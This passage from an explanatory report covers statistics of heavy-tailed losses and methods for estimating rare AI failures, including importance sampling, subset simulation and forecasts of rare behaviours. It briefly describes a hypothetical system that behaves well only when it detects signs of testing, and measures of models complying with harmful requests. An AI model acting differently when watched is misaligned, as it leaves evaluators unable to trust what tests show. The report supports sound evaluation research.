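If the floor is fixed, enough observations bring the expected value back to its true level. Weitzman acknowledged that the problem also disappears if a disaster can affect only a small part of what people own. The failure of a search service can't destroy civilisation, so its losses are limited.

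Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that the choice of distribution matters a great deal, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions that exclude many uncertain situations. In a later paper, Nordhaus attributed the infinite expected loss to fat tails combined with unlimited exposure. Weitzman (2011) replied that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. For AI, their disagreement is largely about whether a system's failures could damage nearly everything people value. If they could, even someone who minimises average loss has to focus most of their effort on the worst outcomes.

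Cirillo and Taleb reached a similar conclusion from historical data on pandemic deaths. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) lists their 2020 work among cases where a model with an infinite average fits better than one with a finite average. A pandemic can't kill more people than are alive, so the true average must be finite. But that limit is so far above most recorded death tolls that the average of past pandemics is a poor guide to the expected number of deaths. According to the same paper, no dataset can prove that an average is infinite, and analysts can instead cut off the distribution or thin its tail beyond some point.

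### Choosing systems by a flawed measure

Heavy tails cause a different problem when a developer tests many systems and picks the one with the best score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied this mathematically. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their model, the measure $M$ is the true goal $G$ plus a discrepancy $\xi$:

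$$M = G + \xi$$

The measure $M$ might be performance in a test, and the goal might be performance in use. Higher values are better for both. The developer keeps only the candidates with the highest $M$.

If the goal and the discrepancy are independent and normally distributed, the correlation between $M$ and $G$ among the selected candidates falls very slowly towards zero as the developer becomes more selective. The result is worse if the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy follows a power law. The expected goal then rises at first, but further selection lowers it to what a random choice would achieve.

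The $k/(k-1)$ rule explains why. To reach a very high score, a candidate with a low $G$ needs a larger discrepancy than one with a high $G$. Under a power law, the larger the discrepancy a candidate needs, the further it overshoots on average. Among the candidates that pass, the worse ones therefore tend to have higher scores. If the goal also has a power-law tail, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. Selecting on the measure works very well when the goal's tail is heavier.

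Falling back to a random choice wastes the developer's effort but isn't catastrophic. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also proved that selection can make the expected goal worse without limit. In their example, the discrepancy depends on the goal and has its heaviest tail where the goal is worst. The discrepancy's mean is still zero, and its variance is the same for every value of the goal. The tail doesn't have to be extreme, since $k$ in the example lies between 3 and 4.

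El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrated the danger of maximizing an imperfect measure with a simulated recommendation system whose designer underestimates how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 settings, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest measure scored 61,099 on it but only 986 on the goal, while the highest goal score among all the settings was 56,539. They don't regard this toy example as compelling evidence about real systems.

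They also speculate that test scores may have no long tail while performance in use does. The discrepancy's long tail would then come from the harm that tests miss. A developer who compares hundreds of models on a short test could prefer one whose rare, enormous losses didn't occur during the test.

### The tail of cyber losses

Losses from cyber attacks and software failures are probably the closest well-studied analogue to losses from AI systems. One fault can affect thousands of organisations that use the same software, and attackers look for such faults.

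Malavasi and colleagues analysed a commercial database of more than 132,000 cyber events from 2008 to 2020. They estimated the tail with Hill's method, which divides each of the largest losses by a threshold, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and uses the reciprocal of that average as the estimate of $k$. Most of the estimates were below 1, which implies an infinite average loss. But only 3,792 events, fewer than 3% of the total, had both a recorded loss and the company details that the study needed. The database is also incomplete, because companies have reasons to keep cyber events secret.

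Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events with several victims. These included four known catastrophes, one of which was the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. Since the claims didn't show total economic losses, the researchers measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims in each year. A power law with $k = 0.74$ fitted these counts, which implies that an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare.

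They used the fit to estimate how often events much larger than the MOVEit breach, the largest in the data, would occur. The last column below shows the size of an event divided by the years between such events, which is a rough minimum for the average yearly loss from events at least that large.

| Size (MOVEit = 1) | Average years between events | Standard deviation (years) | Size ÷ years |
|---|---|---|---|
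| 1 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 27.8 | 40.2 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 205.9 | 621.0 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 906.1 | 4,486.4 | 1.10 |

Henderson and colleagues treat MOVEit as a $2 billion loss, so an event 100 times as large would cost $200 billion. They find it reassuring that insurers should expect one only about once every 206 years, but the last column shows that events nobody has seen account for more of the yearly average than events the size of MOVEit. With $k = 0.74$ and no upper limit on losses, the average is infinite. If the smallest loss is 1 and losses above a cap are counted as equal to the cap, the average is about 20 with a cap of 1,000, 137 with a cap of a million and 839 with a cap of a billion.

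The fit is uncertain, as the standard deviations show. A lognormal distribution and a power law that falls off faster at large sizes both fitted slightly better than the original power law, though not significantly, and both have finite averages. Victim counts may also exaggerate the tail of financial losses if the cost per victim falls as events grow, as some research on data breaches suggests. Companies can limit the damage too. During the NotPetya attack, some switched off their computers when they heard about other victims.

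The historical record, however, contains more very costly events than the fit predicts. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, nine events since 1998 have been at least ten times as costly, whereas the fit would predict about one. Henderson and colleagues note that most of the losses occurred before 2005 and that victim counts only roughly track costs.

Risk models used in practice may assume a thinner tail. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), for example, draws each incident's cost from a lognormal distribution and acknowledges that this understates the most extreme losses.

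### What is known about losses from AI

Nobody seems to have fitted a tail to losses from AI systems in the same way. The public AI Incident Database relies largely on news reports, which rarely give comparable damage figures and don't include how many times similar systems worked without incident. These reports can establish that a kind of failure happens, but not how often or how its severity is distributed.

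Selective reporting can also distort estimates of the tail. Suppose the true $k$ is 1.5, but a loss ten times as large is twice as likely to reach the news. The reported losses will have a $k$ of about 1.2. If companies instead settle their largest losses quietly, the tail will look thinner than it is.

Perrier proposes filling the gap with "lookalike" distributions. For an AI-controlled warehouse robot, an analyst could start with data on older robots and add a small probability of a loss drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts would choose that probability and how heavy the tail is, then revise both as real data arrived. Until those data arrive, the model's tail average mostly reflects the experts' judgement.

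Perrier (2025) gives a theoretical argument for heavy-tailed losses in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*. In this model, a quantity such as computing power or attack intensity varies at random. The system causes no loss while the quantity is below a critical threshold, and jumps to a harmful state above it. Perrier concludes that the losses can follow a power law.

That conclusion depends on how the loss changes beyond the threshold, and the paper uses two incompatible assumptions. If the loss grows without limit as the quantity approaches the threshold from above, almost any smooth distribution of the quantity produces a power law. If the loss instead grows as the quantity moves further past the threshold, the losses have a power-law tail only if the quantity has one. Perrier tests neither version against data, and it isn't clear what the quantity would be in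 a real system.

Researchers have measured heavy tails in cyber losses, and OpenAI has measured how often its models misbehave in some everyday ways. Three claims about losses from AI are still assumptions: that they follow a power law, that their $k$ is similar to the figure for cyber events, and that a few disasters will make up most of the total. These assumptions may be reasonable, especially for AI systems that can carry out cyber attacks, but so far they rest on analogy.

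Better records could test them. Companies would have to report how much they used the system and every loss above a fixed size, public or not, on a common scale. They would also have to identify losses with a common cause, since a thousand reports of one fault are a single event. Even then, the number of large losses would limit what anyone could conclude. The standard error of Hill's estimate is roughly $k$ divided by the square root of the number of losses used. With 100 large losses and an estimate of 1, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.2, so the average could be finite ($k$ above 1) or infinite. Distinguishing a $k$ of 1.1 from a $k$ of 1 would take nearly 500 independent losses, all large enough to belong to the tail.

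## How many tests a rare failure needs

Estimating the tail of the loss distribution can take hundreds of large losses, but random tests may not produce even one if failures are rare. An evaluator can run far fewer tests by concentrating on inputs where failures are likely, but the estimate will be wrong if the system also fails elsewhere.

### Random testing

Suppose a system fails on a fraction $p$ of its tasks. An evaluator runs $n$ tests, each an independent draw from the tasks that the system will meet in use. The chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$, which is 5% when $np$ is about 3. After $n$ tests without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that

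$$p \le \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A higher confidence level raises the limit. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses 99% intervals, so a million tests without a failure give an upper limit of 5.3 in a million instead of 3.

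To show that a failure rate is at most one in a million, an evaluator needs 3 million tests without a failure. A system whose true rate is exactly one in a million has a 5% chance of passing. A system with a tenth of that rate still has a 26% chance of failing at least once. If one failure occurs in $n$ tests, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about $4.7/n$, and the evaluator needs 4.7 million tests in total.

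Estimating the rate takes many more tests than bounding it. The standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of the rate itself, is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

The precision of the estimate depends on how many failures the evaluator sees, and $np$ is the expected number. A standard error of 10% of the true failure rate requires 100 failures, which means 100 million tests at a rate of one in a million. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence of being within 10% of the true rate needs about 384 million tests.

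| Failure rate | Tests without a failure to show that the rate is no higher | Tests to estimate it with a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 100 million |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 100 billion |

If an automated test of a language model costs one cent, the two numbers of tests given for a one-in-a-million failure would cost $30,000 and $1 million. A large developer could afford that, but perhaps not if each test took an AI agent an hour. OpenAI's simulation of deployment is also random testing, so it can't measure failures much rarer than its sample size allows.

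The arithmetic also depends on the evaluator recognising failures correctly. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a system that fails once in a million tasks will appear to fail about 100 times in a million. Running more tests would only give a more precise estimate of the grader's error rate.

### Self-driving cars

Kalra and Paddock, at the research institute RAND, applied the rule to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers at the time had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no more deadly. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

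Waymo has now driven almost the first of these distances. Its listed driverless mileage for five areas totals about 271 million miles through June 2026. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million through March. At that pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, driving 8.8 billion miles would take more than 40 years.

These 271 million miles don't complete RAND's test, which requires that nobody died. Waymo's main safety comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't give a death rate. If one death counted against the cars, the required distance would rise from 275 million to about 435 million miles.

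The data are much more informative about serious crashes, because human drivers have them far more often than fatal ones. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a 95% reduction. That implies about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. The 95% upper limit for a count of three is about eight, which would still be roughly 85% fewer than expected. This calculation assumes that Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate is correct.

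The result may not hold on other roads. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, whereas RAND's figure for human drivers covers the whole country. If the company changed its software substantially along the way, the total distance also combines different systems, and the newest version may have driven only a small part of it.

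### Can testing establish ultra-high reliability?

Commercial aircraft have a far stricter target than cars, at less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing can't establish such a rate for software. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer and 340 years on a thousand running at once.

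Having separate teams write several versions of the program and letting the versions vote doesn't remove the need for this much testing. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will rarely fail together. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that somebody has to show that the failures are independent. Measuring how often two versions fail together is as hard as measuring the ultra-low failure rate itself.

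Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what a long run without failures should lead someone to expect. Suppose a person begins with no opinion about the failure rate, treating every value as equally plausible. After $t$ hours without a failure, the probability of another $s$ hours without one is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

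If $s$ equals $t$, this is one half. A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has only an even chance of running for another year without failing. Someone much more confident than that must have had good reasons before the test began, such as the quality of the design or experience with similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such reasons were strong enough to justify a claim of one in a billion.

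Ordinary failures don't need to be as rare as one in a billion. Testing can easily show that a customer-service model gives a wrong refund less than once in 10,000 conversations, since that takes only 30,000 tests. But testing on this scale doesn't help with failures that nobody could accept even once in a billion uses.

Another reply is that systems accumulate the missing test hours after release. Waymo's mileage shows that a large fleet can quickly collect evidence that no test track could provide. But the public bears the risk in the meantime, so this approach makes sense only if early failures would be tolerable.

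Developers can also combine tests with other evidence. Littlewood and Rushby analysed one way to do this in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012). Suppose a system has a complicated main channel and a backup so simple that it may have no faults at all. Tests show that the main channel fails at most once in 10,000 demands, and experts put the chance that the backup contains any fault at one in 1,000. The system can fail only if the main channel fails and the backup contains a fault, and the probability of both is at most one in 10 million. This avoids the need for 30 million tests, but the result depends on the experts' figure. A large neural network could hardly serve as the backup, but a short program that blocks certain actions might.

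### Importance sampling

Evaluators can also reduce the number of tests they need by targeting inputs on which the system is more likely to fail. Suppose one type of input makes up one in 10,000 of all inputs, and the system fails on 1% of that type and never on anything else. Its overall failure rate is then one in a million. Random testing needs about 100 million tests to estimate this rate with a relative standard error of 10%, because 9,999 in 10,000 tests use inputs on which the system never fails. Testing only the type that causes failures takes about 9,900 tests, which produce about 99 failures. Multiplying the measured failure rate of 1% by that type's share of all inputs, one in 10,000, gives the overall rate of one in a million.

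This is a simple case of importance sampling. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in use, and $Q(x)$ its probability in the test. If $c_i$ is 1 when test $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,c_i$$

Each failure counts for less if the test made its input more common than it is in deployment. In the example, the test makes the dangerous inputs 10,000 times as common, so each failure on them counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure.

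The formula is correct on average only if $Q(x)$ is above zero for every input that could cause a failure in use. Suppose the inputs that $Q$ never samples also fail, once in 500,000 cases. The true failure rate is then about three in a million, but the evaluator still estimates one in a million. The evaluator could not detect the error from the test results, and the confidence interval would be just as narrow.

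Kim and colleagues guard against this by drawing some of their tests from the original distribution. This makes the formula correct on average, but a single estimate can still be far off. Suppose the evaluator runs 10,000 tests on the dangerous type and 10,000 on ordinary inputs. In 98% of cases, no ordinary input fails and the estimate is still about one in a million. In the remaining 2%, one failure raises the estimate to about 100 in a million. These rare overestimates balance the usual underestimate, but an evaluator who runs this procedure once will probably get the underestimate.

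### Learning from weaker versions

To use importance sampling, the evaluator needs to know where failures are likely before having seen many. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) learned this from earlier versions of the same system. A system fails often during training, and those failures may resemble the ones that remain at the end. The team trained a network on them to predict the probability $f(x)$ that the system would fail from starting condition $x$.

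They then chose starting conditions with probability proportional to

$$P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$$

The square root appears because the same starting condition doesn't always lead to the same outcome. If two conditions are equally common and one is 100 times as likely to cause a failure, the evaluator should test it only 10 times as often. A wrong prediction makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, as long as every condition that can cause a failure has a predicted probability above zero.

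The team at DeepMind tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drove a car and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, an agent controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell. The shape of the track or the starting position of the joints was random, and so was the noise in the agent and the simulator. The failure probabilities therefore apply to the simulators' mix of tracks and poses, not to real roads.

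| Tests needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing (median agent) | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor (median agent) | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of 3, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of 3, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The estimates in the last two rows were within a factor of 3 of the true rate 95% of the time. The predictor saved much more work in finding a failure than in estimating the rate, because a search needs only one failure of any kind, while an estimate has to cover every kind of failure in the right proportion.

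The humanoid agent had trained for about 300,000 attempts. A random test of 30,000 attempts would have had a 76% chance of finding no failures. Random testing was also a poor way to choose between systems. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 never failed in the random tests, so random testing could not distinguish between them. With the predictor, the team picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would be expected to pick.

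The method relies on early failures resembling later ones. An agent that has learned not to fall forwards may still fall in a way that was absent from the predictor's training data. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, and using the random estimate if it is based on at least several failures. This at most doubles the number of tests. But random tests are unlikely to reveal a new kind of failure if it is very rare.

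### Arithmetic questions that models get wrong

Kim and colleagues applied importance sampling to language models that had nearly perfect scores on school mathematics. A model with 99.9% accuracy ("three nines") fails 1,000 times in a million, and one with 99.999% accuracy ("five nines") fails 10 times. Ordinary test sets have a few thousand questions at most, which is too few to distinguish between these two accuracy levels.

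The team took nine word problems and varied the names and numbers in each to produce about 100,000 versions. All versions of a problem were equally likely, so the failure rates apply to that uniform mix and not to the questions people ask. The models' answers were also random, so the team took a majority vote over several answers to each question, which removed most of the one-off mistakes and left the questions that a model got wrong repeatedly.

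Those failures were highly concentrated. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came from versions in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In a problem about coffee, 86% of failures by a model from the Qwen family came from versions with a ratio of "1" cup of water. That model often converted cups into teaspoons when the problem didn't call for it.

Kim and colleagues found such patterns with the cross-entropy method. They first chose all values equally often, then made the values that appeared in failures more common in the next round. After ten rounds they estimated the failure rate by importance sampling. The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem. Most savings were below a factor of 10, and there was almost no saving where failures were common and scattered.

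On one problem, all three models in the study were more than 99.9% accurate, yet their failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4:

| Model | Estimated failures per million questions |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 254 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 328 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 614 |

These are small models, and the majority vote makes them more reliable than they would be for someone who asks once. Kim and colleagues expect the method to save less without the vote, because one-off mistakes are harder to predict. Since the failures are concentrated, developers may be able to remove most of them by fixing a few calculations.

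### Rare answers to a fixed question

Evaluators can also apply importance sampling to a model's answers instead of to the questions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses this method to estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed question.

For this, the researchers modify the original model so that it gives harmful answers more often. They sample answers from the modified version and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. Calculating these probabilities requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use the method on a model they can reach only through a company's service.

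*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that its method needs only 500 samples to estimate the probability of a harmful answer when that probability is around one in 10,000, and that it generally needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than random testing. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, 500 random samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

A test with 313 harmful requests showed the need for repeated sampling. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it gave only its most likely answer. After 10,000 samples per request, it had complied at least once with 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A Llama model also appeared safer than a Qwen model after a few samples but less safe after 1,000.

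The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per question. This is a good check for a probability of one in 100 but a weak one for one in 10,000, because at that rate 10,000 samples have a 37% chance of containing no harmful answer. The paper also gives an estimate of about five in a trillion, which no test of this size could confirm.

The probability for one wording is also a poor guide to the probability for another. The team had another model reword the requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability rose from about one in 7 million to one in 700 with the most harmful of 25 rewordings. To estimate a failure rate in use from such figures, an evaluator would also need to know how often people send each wording.

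Pernice and Aranguri instead blend a less safe version of a model with the original in different proportions and measure how often each blend gives harmful answers. The logarithm of this rate fell roughly in a straight line as the share of the original model increased, so they extended the line to the original alone. Here too the question is fixed and only the answer is random. They took requests that the original model, Qwen 3 4B, had refused 100 times and tested whether the method could pick out those the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. It matched random testing with up to 30 times fewer samples and did better than importance sampling. This shows that the method can rank requests, but not how accurate its estimated rates are. The straight line is also only an observed pattern, and it would not hold for a model that behaves differently near the original end of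 the blend.

### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Subset simulation, which engineers developed to estimate small failure probabilities, treats a rare event as the last of several increasingly severe ones. If $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_m$ are events in which each includes the next, and $F_m$ is the failure, then

$$P(F_m) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m \mid F_{m-1})$$

A probability of one in a million can be the product of six probabilities of one in ten, and each of these is easy to measure. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use this approach in a method called RARETRAP:

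1. Draw 1,000 random prompts, and score the severity of the model's response to each.
2. Keep the 100 most severe cases. The lowest score among them becomes the first threshold.
3. Make small random changes to these prompts, rejecting any change that takes the score below the threshold, until there are 1,000 cases above it.
4. Repeat with higher thresholds until at least a tenth of the cases reach the target severity, and multiply the fractions.

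The behaviours they studied were extremely long responses and endless repetition, which waste computing time. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a medium reasoning setting, the target was a response of at least 6,000 tokens. The successive thresholds were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and 23.3% of the final set reached the target. The estimate was therefore

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.233 = 0.000233$$

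or about one in 4,300. This took 3,700 runs, because each set after the first reuses 100 old cases and adds 900. In 3,700 random tests, the evaluator would expect to see fewer than one such response.

At a failure rate of one in a million, the method would take 5,500 runs. If all the cases were independent, the standard error would be about 23%, and random testing would need about 18 million tests to match that. The real error is larger because each new prompt is a slightly altered copy of an old one.

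Subset simulation also needs near misses. A response of 2,000 tokens is a step towards one of 6,000, but some failures have no milder form. If a model behaves perfectly until it receives one particular phrase, no score will show that a prompt is getting closer to the phrase. Uesato and colleagues didn't use subset simulation because their agents either failed or didn't, with no near misses.

The probabilities in RARETRAP hold for an artificial distribution of prompts. A computer draws a random list of 200 numbers and converts it into a string of 40 tokens, using a small language model's numerical representation of its vocabulary. The result is usually nothing like a question a person would ask. The ten open-weight models were set to choose the most likely token at every step, so only their input is random. The two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, sampled their tokens, so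 their output is random as well.

Changing the small model changes the distribution of prompts, which sometimes greatly affects the results. One Nemotron model produced responses of at least 20,000 tokens for 54.5% of prompts under one distribution and 0.93% under another. Eshra and colleagues describe their figures as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. A developer can use them to compare models on the same prompts, but not to forecast failures.

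In four configurations, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% interval from random testing. The team claims accuracy only for the range of probabilities it could check this way.

### Failures that no search can find

All these methods need to find at least some failures or near misses. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, has looked for methods that don't. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives a reason such methods would be useful. A system that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test might almost never miss those signs during testing, so a search could easily miss the problem. Even a rough estimate of its tiny chance of failure could distinguish it from a harmless system.

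The center's example is an alarm that goes off only when 20 features of a network are active at once. If each is active on one input in 100, and they are independent, the probability is $(1/100)^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$. Random search could not find such an input in practice, but multiplying the individual probabilities still gives an estimate of how rare it is. That estimate could be far too low if the features are not independent. If all 20 always occurred together, the probability would be one in 100.

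*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares this kind of reasoning with importance sampling. Each method estimated how often small language models with one, two or four layers would produce a particular next token. The models always output their most likely token, so the only randomness was in the input, which came from eight artificial distributions that generated each token independently. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, and each method could use about 65,000 runs of the model.

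Two forms of importance sampling did best. The better of two methods that extrapolated from the network's internal activity came next and also beat random testing. The Alignment Research Center still sees a use for such extrapolation methods when a search can't succeed. For example, a good hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the function as random makes the probability of that output easy to estimate.

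Later work found weaknesses in both approaches. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling over inputs often finds no example of the rarest outputs and so estimates their probability as zero. Methods based on internal activity tend to overestimate the probability of rare events, because the activity has heavy tails and its components are not independent.

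The Alignment Research Center has since concentrated on simpler networks. It conjectures that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the network's structure can do at least as well. *Low probability estimation* calls this the matching sampling principle. The estimates in the center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* clearly beat random sampling, but only for wide networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder because training creates structure that could make 20 apparently unrelated features occur together.

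## Forecasting the riskiest query from a small test

A developer might test a language model on a thousand queries and then release it to people who send billions. The riskiest of those billions will almost certainly be riskier than any query in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly from Anthropic, tried to forecast how much riskier without searching for the query itself. They measured how quickly risk rises among the riskiest test queries and assumed that it keeps rising in the same way.

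### Three measures of risk

The method starts from the elicitation probability $p(x)$ of each query $x$, which is the chance that a sampled answer shows the behaviour. A single answer either shows the behaviour or doesn't, so even if every answer in a test was harmless, one query may have had a one in ten chance of producing the behaviour and another a one in a million chance.

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for $n$ queries drawn at random:

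- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the $n$ queries.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once, which is $1-\prod_i(1-p(x_i))$.

Worst-query risk resembles the version of worst-case loss that averages over answers and takes the maximum over queries. But worst-query risk takes the maximum over a random sample of $n$ queries, so it tends to grow with $n$ and excludes queries that nobody sends.

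Aggregate risk resembles an average because, when it is small, it is roughly $n$ times the mean elicitation probability, which equals the average loss if every failure has a loss of 1. Behaviour frequency is the inverse of a quantile, giving the fraction of queries whose risk is above a chosen level. None of the three measures accounts for how bad a failure is.

### Extending a straight line

Let $Q(n)$ be the threshold such that one query in $n$ has an elicitation probability at or above it. Jones and colleagues use $Q(n)$ as their forecast of worst-query risk among $n$ queries. A test of 1,000 queries gives a rough estimate of $Q(1{,}000)$ but no direct information about $Q(1{,}000{,}000)$.

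They first convert each elicitation probability into a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score can be any number, and converting it back always gives a probability between 0 and 1. Let $S(\psi)$ be the fraction of queries that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory suggests that for many distributions, the logarithm of this fraction is nearly a straight line at high scores:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

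The slope $a$ is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. If $\psi_n$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, then $S(\psi_n) = 1/n$. Substituting this gives $-\log n = a\psi_n + b$, and therefore

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

The original paper prints $\log n - b$ in this formula, which doesn't follow from the line before it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the correct sign. Converting the score back into a probability gives

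$$-\log Q(n) = e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}$$

Since $a$ is negative, every tenfold increase in $n$ divides $-\log Q(n)$ by the same number. Jones and colleagues estimate $a$ and $b$ by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the cutoff for the top 1% is an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the cutoff for the top 0.1% is one in 100,000. In base-ten logarithms, $-\log p$ falls from 6 to 5, so each tenfold increase in queries divides $-\log p$ by 1.2.

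| Queries | $-\log_{10} Q(n)$ | Forecast worst-query risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 4.17 | 0.007% |
| 100,000 | 3.47 | 0.03% |
| 1 million | 2.89 | 0.13% |
| 1 billion | 1.67 | 2.1% |

With the sign as printed, the forecast for a million queries would be 98% instead of 0.13%. The mistake is presumably only in the printed formula, since forecasts made with that sign could hardly have matched the measurements.

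The same line gives the other two measures. About one query in 100 million should have an elicitation probability above 1%. Adding up the forecast probabilities for the riskiest 1% of a million queries gives about a 6% chance that at least one of them produces a failure. The riskiest query contributes only about a fiftieth of that. Finding and blocking it would barely change the aggregate risk, though it would greatly reduce the worst-query risk if the next riskiest query were much safer.

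### Forecasts of dangerous answers

Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each question, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful write 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer. They discarded prompts that contained a key word from the answer. They then measured elicitation probabilities for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two corresponding base models.

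In most of these experiments, the behaviour was answering the question with one particular sentence. Researchers can calculate the probability of a fixed sentence in a single pass through the model, however small that probability is. Whole sentences rarely had high enough probabilities to measure behaviour frequency, so those experiments used the probability of the key word given the start of the sentence.

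The team made forecasts using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the actual results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. For aggregate risk, they reused queries and compared against up to 500,000. The baseline was a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so predicts the extremes mainly from ordinary queries. The errors below are averages in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

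| Result | Straight-line forecast | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk, share of underestimates | 34% | 72% |
| Behaviour frequency, error | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, and an error of 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The straight-line forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the 72% figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell with larger tests, from about 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

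Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, reports that 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but that figure is for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The 72% figure covers all combinations of test and deployment size, including tests of only 100 queries.

A model can word dangerous instructions in many ways, so the probability of one sentence is a poor measure of harm. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted the answers that contained the key word anywhere. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the highest value in the test would stay the highest gave an error of 0.47.

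These errors are much smaller than 1.7 partly because 100 answers can't measure an elicitation probability below 1%, which limits how large the errors can be. Small samples can also make the riskiest query look riskier than it is. If 1,000 queries all had a true elicitation probability of 1% and each were answered 100 times, the highest observed rate would typically be 5% or 6%.

### Forecasts of misaligned choices

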